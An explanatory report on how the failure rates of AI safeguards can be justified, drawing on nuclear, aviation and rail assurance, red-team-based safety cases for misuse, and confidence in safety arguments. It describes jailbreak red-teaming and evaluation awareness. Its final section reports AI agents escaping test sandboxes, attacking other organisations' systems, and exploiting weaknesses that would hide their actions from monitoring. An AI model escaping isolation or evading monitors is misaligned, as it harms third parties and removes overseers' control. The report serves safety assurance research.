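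The paper cites a result by Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) that covers redundant components whose failures may depend on each other in any way. In that case, separate clean tests of the components prove no more than the same total number of tests of the whole system. For two filters, the reason is simple. If both fail together at rate *q*, each must fail at a rate of at least *q*. The chance that *n*₁ tests of one filter and *n*₂ tests of the other are all clean is therefore at most

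(1 − *q*)^(*n*₁ + *n*₂)

The pair would have exactly this chance of passing *n*₁ + *n*₂ tests as a whole.

Suppose a developer tests each of two filters 150 times and finds no failures. If the filters fail independently, these 300 tests support an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence, on the rate at which both fail together. Without that assumption, the same tests support a bound of only 1 in 100, so the assumption alone makes the developer's claim 100 times stronger.

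### Evidence for partial independence

A developer can make shared failures less likely by choosing safeguards that work in different ways. For example, a fixed limit on which systems an agent can reach does not depend on how a language model interprets a request, so clever wording alone should not defeat it. Different designs are only a reason to expect fewer shared failures, though, so developers still have to measure how often the safeguards fail together.

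A very simple layer might contain no faults. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, studies how to use this possibility when assessing a pair of systems. Suppose that a filter is known to miss 1 in 100 requests, and the developer has good grounds for assigning a 90 percent probability that the second layer never fails in its intended use. Even if a faulty second layer would miss everything the filter misses, the probability that a request gets past both is at most 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. This argument might work for a simple access control, but hardly for a language model that judges whether text is harmful.

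To measure how much the layers' failures overlap, testers need to send the same requests to every layer and record every verdict, including those on requests that an earlier layer would have blocked. Suppose that the first filter misses 100 of 10,000 independent harmful requests and the second catches 95 of those. Both filters then miss five requests, so the upper limit on their joint failure rate is about 10.5 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. The developer can claim this without assuming that the filters fail independently, but only for requests from the same source.

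Measuring overlap still requires large tests. To show with 95 percent confidence that the second filter misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the requests that get past the first, a tester needs 299 such requests with no further misses. If the first filter misses 1 in 100, finding them takes about 29,900 harmful requests, almost as many as testing the pair directly for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The method saves work mainly when the second layer is expensive to test, as when it involves human reviewers.

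For deliberate attacks, the red team has to attack the assembled system, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show that attacking each layer separately can make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Testers also need to check that the layers stay the same. In Yang's main data collection, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches for one language model with a different version from the one requested, and in 36 of those 50 the change was visible only in the log entry for each call. A developer who relies on measured overlap would have to measure it again after such a change.

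## How aviation, nuclear and rail engineering justify very low failure rates

Aircraft, reactors and railways depend on systems whose required failure rates are too low to confirm by testing before the systems enter service. Regulators can still approve these systems because they accept other evidence besides tests. Whether developers of language models can argue in the same way depends on what that other evidence is and why it works.

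### Targets and their units

The best-known target, from civil aviation, is that a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, cites a US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular for this figure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the limit excluded software faults at the time. They explain that the target is not excessive because, across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that just meets it has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

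IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. Each level has one range of failure rates for systems that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for systems that run continuously. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces both ranges and gives the amount of failure-free experience that would support the strict end of each, shown here for 99 percent confidence.

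| Level | Failures per demand | Failures per hour | Clean demands | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 460,000 | 4.6 billion |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 46,000 | 460 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 4,600 | 46 million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 460 | 4.6 million |

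Daniels and Tudor print 460,000 hours in the last cell. This is probably a misprint, because they give 3 million hours for the lower confidence level of 95 percent.

The two kinds of rate are not interchangeable. A shutdown system that has to act once a year and fails once in 20,000 demands will fail about once in 20,000 years. A filter with the same failure rate that faces 20,000 harmful requests a day will fail about once a day. Both would reach level 4 in the on-demand column, but that column is meant for systems that rarely have to act.

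Railways use the per-hour ranges as tolerable hazard rates for each function. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the train manufacturer Alstom, gives the Copenhagen metro as an example. Speed control and the interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements, are at level 4, while door control is at level 3. A level 4 function is allowed to fail about once in 100,000 years at the strict end of the range and once in 11,000 years at the lenient end.

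Engineers rate nuclear protection systems by their probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when it is needed. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) gives a requirement of 1 in 10 million for the whole protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor from the 1990s, and 1 in a billion for a later British design. Engineers claim much lower reliability for a single software system. British guidelines from the early 1990s did not let anyone assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

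### How long a test would take

A system that fails at a constant rate of λ per hour has a probability of e^(−λ*t*) of running for *t* hours without a failure. Setting this probability to 1 percent gives *t* = 4.6/λ, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. To show with 99 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than one failure per 100,000 hours, a tester needs about 460,000 failure-free hours, or 53 years with one copy of the system. Showing the same for one failure per billion hours takes 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years.

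A book chapter on the standard, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, rounds the first figure to nearly 500,000 hours. It describes the result as 99 percent confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure. That is too strong, because software that fails once per 100,000 hours on average has only a 37 percent chance of running that long without failing. The chapter is right, however, that the software must stay the same throughout such a test, the test conditions must match future use, and the testers must catch every failure.

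In the 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail once every 10 billion hours on average. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95 percent confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

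Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing to meet the ten-hour target, while one that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years. Protection systems benefit from this because testers can simulate thousands of emergencies that would rarely occur in a real plant. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that engineers extensively tested Sizewell B's protection software this way after the reactor was licensed. The results supported a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

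By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubts were now whether the simulation was accurate and whether the program that checked the results could be trusted. Tests of language models have the same problem. Testers can easily run many prompts, but graders miss failures and test prompts differ from real requests.

### Why repairs and clean runs do not close the gap

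Developers normally repair the faults that a test finds, and they could extrapolate from the improvement to estimate how many repairs a program needs. Butler and Finelli tried this with six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would meet the ten-hour target, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

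Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so the faults left after each repair are rarer. In data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed in 1993, the average time between failures increased less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time increased almost twelvefold. A developer who patches each jailbreak that a red team finds should expect similarly slow improvement if some jailbreaks are much harder to find than others. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failures can show that it did not.

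Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean run implies about the future. They start from near ignorance, treating every failure rate as equally likely. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is then

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50 percent chance of running for another 1,000 without one, and only a 0.1 percent chance of running for another million. It would need to have already run for a billion hours without a failure to have a 50 percent chance of doing so for another billion.

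Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. But a more favourable prior has to provide nearly all of the confidence. In one of their examples, an engineer sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and gives it even odds of running for a million. The prior had already put the chance at 46 percent, so the test added only four percentage points.

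### What engineers rely on besides tests

Engineers can test a prototype of a bridge or a pressure vessel under more stress than it will face in use, and if it holds, it should also hold under less. Software lacks this continuity, because it can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on a very similar one. Engineers therefore try to keep safety functions simple enough to analyse completely. They put these functions in separate hardware where they can, and change proven designs in small steps. Littlewood and Strigini mention that a nuclear protection system could in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system.

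Engineers also analyse how a system could fail. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways each component can fail and work out the consequences. To build a fault tree, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If they know how often each component fails, they can calculate how often to expect the accident without waiting for one to happen.

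Redundancy lets each system meet a less demanding target. Sizewell B has a software-based protection system and a simpler one built in hardware, either of which can shut down the reactor. The software was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. According to Bishop and colleagues, a review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for the hardware system. Regulators resolved the disagreement by accepting this less demanding target before the large simulated test, based on the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the program.

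A simple backup is particularly useful if it might contain no faults at all, as in the argument from Zhao in the previous section. The chapter on the standard adds the possibility that a shared cause, such as a misunderstood requirement, disables both systems. If *C* is the probability of such a cause, *P*ᴬ the probability that the main system fails and *P*ᴮ the probability that the backup is imperfect, then the probability that both fail is at most

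*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*ᴬ × *P*ᴮ

The chapter's example uses 1 in 1,000 for each of the last two. For *C*, it uses 1 in 100,000, which it gives as the lowest value anyone may claim in the British nuclear industry. The total is 1.1 in 100,000, and more than 90 percent of it comes from the shared cause.

Testing directly for such shared causes would take too long, which was the original problem. Butler and Finelli give the example of two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Testers could run them together for a century and probably never see a joint failure, even if joint failures were 1,000 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently.

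### Operating history and gradual exposure

Some products do eventually show very low failure rates in use. Engineers usually introduce a new design in small numbers and extend its use as long as no failures occur. An operator who started out knowing almost nothing about a design's reliability would have to do this very slowly. Under the formula for clean runs, each stage could add only a ninth to the total operating time so far if the chance of a failure in that stage were to stay at 10 percent. Going from 1,000 hours to a billion would take about 131 stages, and the chance of completing them all without a failure would be about one in a million.

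Gradual exposure is therefore very unlikely to avoid failure altogether from such a starting point, but it limits how many people a fault can harm before engineers discover it. This is a good reason to release a language model gradually when the likely failures are small, but not when a single failure could be catastrophic.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest openly accepting a less strict requirement for the first years of operation. The decision to deploy would then be a political and social judgement about acceptable risk, made without overstating the technical evidence.

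### Whether careful development justifies a number

IEC 61508 recommends stricter development practices at each higher safety integrity level, but following the level 4 practices does not show that software has a level 4 failure rate. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, also has graded levels and states that no failure rate follows from them.

In their retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what the practices it recommends show. The two researchers knew of little hard evidence that the practices work. For example, nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion. Sampling some of a factory's thousands of identical parts gives information about the others, but software teams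 rarely build the same thing twice, and even an organisation with an excellent process can produce seriously flawed software.

A development method's good track record gives only limited confidence in the next system it produces. If ten systems have all met their targets, the uniform prior used earlier for clean tests still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will miss.

Daniels and Tudor have much more confidence in careful development than in failure statistics. They report that in nearly 30 years no passenger jet was lost because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to carry out its requirements. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service in 2021. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would log a billion hours in about 12 years, and a billion hours without such a loss would support an upper limit of about three losses per billion hours. That limit is impressive,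 but it is an average over many different programs, and nobody could have established it when the first of them entered service.

The record also leaves out accidents in which the requirements themselves were dangerous. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. A language model's safeguard could fail in the same way by correctly applying a policy that overlooks some kind of harm.

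Daniels and Tudor object to failure statistics, arguing that software does not fail with the same probability each time it runs. A program that mishandles 29 February could run without failure from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, more than 35,000 hours, and then fail the next day. Bishop and colleagues answer that such a failure is certain once the circumstances arise, but that probability describes engineers' uncertainty about which circumstances cause failures and when they will occur. The test in the leap-year example left out an important condition, which does not make failure rates meaningless. The example does support Daniels and Tudor's warning against trusting a long failure-free record when nobody has examined the conditions behind it, though their own case for DO-178C also relies on a long failure-free record.

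Part of the dispute comes from confusing evidence that software may have no faults with evidence that it fails at some particular low rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that development practices aim to prevent or remove faults. Good practices are therefore evidence of the first kind.

### Combining a chance of perfection with clean operation

Bishop and colleagues use this idea in a method that makes few assumptions about what an engineer believes. Suppose an engineer is 99 percent sure that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands and cannot be more precise. The most pessimistic belief that fits this gives a 99 percent probability to a failure rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 and 1 percent to a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 1.05 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent of doubt.

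Even a short clean test rules out a system that always fails. After 50 clean demands, the most pessimistic estimate is about 1 in 1,750, but it can never fall below 1 in 2,000 because the engineer has not said that the rate might be lower. It could fall further if the engineer also gave a probability that the system has no faults. The table applies the paper's formula to the same example.

| Prior chance of no faults | Estimate before testing, per 10,000 demands | After 1,000 clean demands |
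|---|---|---|
| 0% | 105 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 102 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.3 |

For longer tests, the formula is less pessimistic than Bishop and colleagues claim. It assumes that if the system has faults, its failure rate is most likely exactly 1 in 2,000. A system with that rate would almost certainly have failed during 10,000 demands, so a test without failures nearly rules it out. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands is more likely to pass the test, and it also fits the engineer's statement. After 10,000 demands without a failure, and with a 50 percent prior chance of no faults, the formula gives an estimate of 3.3 failures per million demands. If the system's likely failure rate is 1 in 10,000 instead, the estimate is about 27 per million. The method still works, but the user must find the worst case again as the test gets longer.

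The method also depends on a credible prior probability that the system is perfect. Bishop and colleagues suggest that an engineer could base this probability on a simple function, a simple design and formal verification. As with Zhao's argument, a simple access control might qualify, but a filter based on a language model would not. For such a filter, the pessimistic estimate of the failure rate cannot fall below the rate the engineer was already prepared to claim.

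### Where language models differ

Railway engineers have so far kept AI out of safety-critical functions. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare the tolerable hazard rates with the 80 to 99 percent accuracy that developers typically aim for in AI models. A detector with 99 percent accuracy that made one judgement a second would be wrong 36 times an hour. Not every error would endanger a train, but that rate is still far above one hazard in 100 million hours.

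Engineers can specify when a reactor should shut down, but nobody has fully specified which answers a language model should refuse. Navaie therefore uses the aviation target only as an analogy. AI safety research lacks historical accident rates, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions, so a specific number would have no clear meaning. Navaie keeps the principle that evidence should be more rigorous when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse.

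The analysis of failure modes also works poorly for language models. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that engineers developed such techniques for hardware, whose components fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of flaws in its design. Engineers can inspect the design of conventional software, but the developer of a machine learning model designs how it learns without specifying what it learns. A list of the model's components would tell engineers little about which requests it will mishandle.

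When engineers estimate failure rates from operating records, they also assume that demands on the system arise independently of its weaknesses. A pressure surge in a reactor is no more likely because a particular valve is faulty. Attackers, however, look for gaps in a language model's safeguards, so a long record of ordinary use is weak evidence of how well the safeguards will resist them.

Language models do have one advantage over reactors, because they accumulate operating experience very quickly. A filter that handles a million requests a day handles 60 million in two months. If it failed on none of them, the upper limit on its failure rate for such traffic would be 1 in 20 million. But most requests are harmless and do not test whether the filter catches harmful ones. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the record contains only 6,000 relevant trials, and the limit is 1 in 2,000. To confirm that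 the filter caught all 6,000, the developer would also need a second detector that is better than the filter.

Frequent updates reduce the value of this record. Daniels and Tudor say that any change to the software restarts the count, unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data. An engineer can sometimes show that a change to a small program affects only one function, but this is much harder to show for a language model, because retraining can change its behaviour on any request. A developer who updates a model every two months may never have a long record for the version in use.

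### Adapting the methods

Despite these problems, Khlaaf still sees safety engineering as relevant to AI. She argues that developers have borrowed the wrong parts of it and should begin with the operational design domain, a description of the conditions under which a system should work properly. The idea comes from self-driving cars, which engineers assess for stated conditions because a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design.

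For a language model, the description would include the application, the users and the people the system could affect. Developers would assess the hazards separately for each use, such as answering customers' questions at a bank or helping chemists plan experiments. This makes it easier to define the question and choose test prompts. It does not provide a failure rate, and Khlaaf treats estimating the likelihood of each harm as an unsolved problem.

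The boundaries also have to be enforceable. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe a system for inspecting welds from photographs, whose domain sets limits on the image's brightness, its rotation (30 degrees either way) and any shift of the part (5 millimetres). Software can measure all of these and reject an image outside the limits. A boundary such as "questions from chemistry students" can't be measured this way, and an attacker can pretend to be a student. Keeping a general chatbot's users within its domain would require another filter, which could also fail.

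*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows the concerns of safety engineering but not its numerical targets. It applies measures of qualities such as consistency and robustness to 15 models on two benchmarks. Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy improved more. The consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The score is useful for finding erratic behaviour, but it cannot show that a rare failure is rare enough. The study also leaves out deliberate attacks.

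The lesson from Sizewell B may transfer best to language models, because it does not depend on understanding the model. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing systems so that nobody needs to assume their software has an extremely low failure rate. A developer could assume that a language model's safeguards will fail once in 100 serious attempts, and then limit the harm a failure can cause. For an AI agent, this could mean withholding access to dangerous equipment or requiring a person to approve each irreversible action. Limiting the harm is much harder when a chatbot gives out dangerous information, because the developer cannot control what happens after the chatbot answers.

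## Safety cases and confidence in the argument itself

Regulators approved the protection system at Sizewell B on the basis of several kinds of evidence. Engineers usually combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI companies use them too, because companies should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

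A safety case begins with a top claim, for example that an AI assistant does not raise the risk of some harm above a stated level. The developer divides this claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and keeps dividing those until each can be supported directly by evidence, such as a test result, an expert's assessment or a company policy. Anything the developer relies on without showing it to be true is an assumption. If a necessary sub-claim is false, the argument fails, although the top claim may still be true.

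### From red-team hours to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete safety case for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could give dangerous help without safeguards. The top claim, which the developer has to show is true, is that the safeguards keep the expected large-scale harm from misuse below a threshold, which could be a number of deaths per year.

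The safety case supports its main claim with three sub-claims. The first is that the only serious danger comes from novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who follow one known route to harm. The second is that the safeguards and the developer's policies keep the risk from that route below the threshold. The third is that the safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

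To support the claim about the safeguards, the developer needs to know how much effort it takes to get around them. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route, and each member of a red team tries to get them answered, in any order. A grader scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each person's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The curve is more informative than the time to a first universal jailbreak, which AISI reports, because it shows how much effort each further answer takes.

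The developer tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses and the results would vary more. In the main test, the system only notifies red-teamers when it would have banned them. Another team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and the developer adds that time to a red-teamer's total for each ban. If opening an account takes two days, five bans add ten days. The team cannot try illegal ways of getting past the checks, so experts have to allow for those when setting the added time.

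An "uplift model" then converts effort into risk. The expected harm per year is

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time people put into an attempt, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards delay progress. If an attacker sends *Q* requests a day and needs a time *E*(*r*) to get *r* requests past the safeguards, then

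*p*(with safeguards, at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(without safeguards, at time *r*/*Q*)

The developer calculates the harm with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the harm that would occur with no assistant. The printed formula for the harm with no assistant uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards. This must be a misprint, since the paper defines a separate curve for people who have no assistant.

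In a simplified example of the model, with invented numbers, there are 20 attempts a year, and 5 percent of those that last long enough succeed.

| Situation | Days of work needed | Attempts that last that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 5% | 0.05 |

The assistant adds 0.48 successes a year without safeguards and 0.03 with them. If 10 percent of attempts, rather than 5 percent, lasted 90 days, the safeguarded assistant would add 0.08, nearly three times as much, with no change in the red team's results.

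### What the developer measures and what experts judge

Most of the inputs to this calculation are not measurements.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time to get requests past the safeguards | Red-team test |
| Time lost to each ban | Separate test, adjusted by experts |
| What a novice could do with an unprotected assistant | Expert estimate from capability tests |
| Number of attempts, time invested and damage | Expert judgement |
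| Chance of success with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| Whether the requests represent the route to harm | Expert judgement |
| Whether other routes matter | Expert judgement of capability tests |
| Response to new attacks | Company policy |

Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions behind it and acknowledge that some are false. But they say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. One assumption is that a fixed number of attempts occur each year. If a capable assistant encouraged more people to try, the developer would have to raise that number in advance. Another is that the assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. If the assistant also helped people do more damage, this assumption would be false and the model would understate the risk.

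The case also has to show that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. Part of the evidence is that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That was a reasonable view in May 2025, but later findings on evaluation awareness have weakened it. Another part of the evidence is that even a model with aims of its own would have little reason to help a novice cause this harm, and that has held up better.

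The red team is conservative by design. The developer hires people for their skill at defeating safeguards, pays them more when they succeed, and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company. They should therefore do better than novices, but their results provide little evidence about what a well-funded group could do. The case rules out such groups in its first sub-claim, and red-teaming within the case cannot show whether the experts are wrong that only novices matter.

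### The one-month window

After release, many more people look for ways around the safeguards. The developer therefore keeps the red team working and lets it search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant.

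Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, but they show how to check whether it is short enough. They simulate many attempts that start at different times, then suppose that a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. One month would be much too long for a harm that someone could cause within days, and they leave such cases unsolved.

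Even in the example, the margin is smaller than it looks. The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the month in the safety case begins when the developer identifies the growing risk. A developer who took ten weeks to learn of a jailbreak and then used the full month would be too late. A footnote avoids this by including the time to notice the problem in the month, but that commits the developer to a faster response. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not attract more attackers, which is doubtful if it becomes widely known.

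### Confidence and defeaters

A reader of such a case still has to decide how much to believe it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies how to judge this. As with a clean test, confidence in the claim is separate from the level of risk claimed, and a weaker claim is easier to support.

The paper applies Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. Assessors check that the conclusion follows from the sub-claims and weigh the evidence for each one. They also look for defeaters, which are specific reasons a step might be wrong. A defeater for the misuse case might be that the test requests leave out an easier route to the same harm, or that attackers share a jailbreak privately, where the red team does not see it. The developer then has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the remaining risk.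 Barrett and colleagues recommend that people from outside the company help search for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

Assurance 2.0 also includes ways to combine confidence in the parts of an argument into confidence in the whole. The cautious way is to add up the chances that each part is wrong. If an argument needs seven claims and each has a 0.7 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 4.9 percent, however the errors are related. The chance that all seven are right is therefore at least 95.1 percent, and it rises only to 95.2 percent if the errors are independent. So even 95 percent confidence in a small argument requires 99.3 percent confidence in each part. Barrett and colleagues found this for a seven-part fragment of a case about cyberattacks, and they expect high confidence to be harder to reach for a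 whole case.

The misuse case has at least ten claims at its lowest level. If experts were 95 percent sure of each and their errors were independent, they could be only about 60 percent sure that all ten were true. Confidence can be higher if the argument does not depend on every claim. Two separate arguments for the same claim leave less doubt than one, but as with layered safeguards, the benefit is smaller if they share errors.

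It is hard to derive a figure like 99.3 percent for a claim such as that novices will rarely persist for three months. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing a panel of experts with language models, using a variation of the Delphi method, in which panel members give estimates and revise them after seeing the others' reasons. Other people can repeat this procedure and read the reasoning. But the panel could give the same wrong answer every time, and language models tend to share errors. Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are very difficult to obtain, but trying to produce them improves the safety case.

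### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not most of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Writing it changes what they build. AI safety cases usually begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and crash-free test flights are only one part of the evidence.

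They warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. They also object to details, such as a published template in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument to explain why the evidence is sufficient. The long record of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust them in AI unless AI developers adopt the practices that made them useful elsewhere.

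Part of this criticism does not apply to the misuse case, because it requires the developer to keep testing throughout deployment and to act on the results. But the case starts with a model that already has dangerous abilities. Removing dangerous material from the training data appears only as background, whereas a safety engineer would want to know why the developer had not done that first.

Greenblatt, another critic, thinks that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. The best reply to both criticisms is that a structured case at least exposes its assumptions. A reader of the misuse case can see that one month is arbitrary, that experts supplied the number of attempts, and that the argument covers only novices. A list of red-team results would leave the same assumptions unstated. Stating the assumptions does not make them true, and it helps only if someone with the power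 to delay a release reads the case critically.

### How doubt limits a claim of low risk

A very low risk estimate can be less believable than a moderate one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the condition that the argument is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. (The misprint in the uplift formula is a harmless example of the last.) The overall risk therefore has two parts:

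P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety case puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. If there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The total risk is about 1 in 9,900, roughly 100 times the claimed risk. Lowering the claimed risk further barely reduces the total, as the table shows for the same 1 percent chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

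| Chance that the argument is flawed | Claimed risk of 1 in 10,000 | Claimed risk of 1 in a million | Claimed risk of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 920 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Barrett and colleagues found 95 percent confidence very hard to reach, and even that leaves a 5 percent chance of a flaw in the argument. If a flaw carries the same 1 percent chance of harm, the total risk is at least 1 in 2,000. Another million clean tests would reduce the risk the developer claims, but not this minimum, unless they also made a flaw in the argument less likely.

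Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Mangano spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster there. No chain of human reasoning is that reliable, so the figure cannot be the overall probability of disaster. This doesn't mean the collider is dangerous, because if the reasoning is flawed, the risk depends on everything else people know about colliders and may still be tiny.

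The chance of harm if the argument is flawed is thus the least certain number in the calculation, because it must come from outside the argument. It is probably higher for AI safeguards than for the collider, since a developer writes a safety case for misuse only when tests have shown that the model can give dangerous help. Developers can reduce this chance by limiting what a failure could lead to. They can also offer a second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions. If each argument has an independent 1 percent chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls to about 2 in a million.

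### When isolation failed

Developers test and train AI agents in sandboxes, and a safety case for this work would naturally assume that the isolation holds. In 2026, several developers found that this common assumption was wrong. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped from their test environments over the summer and sometimes broke into other organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the incident was "unprecedented".

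OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks, isolating untrusted code more strictly and tightening network restrictions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 20 September, a configuration error nevertheless gave a model in training limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

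OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the repaired environments, and the agents found further, previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed these before training resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, said that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several more weaknesses. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

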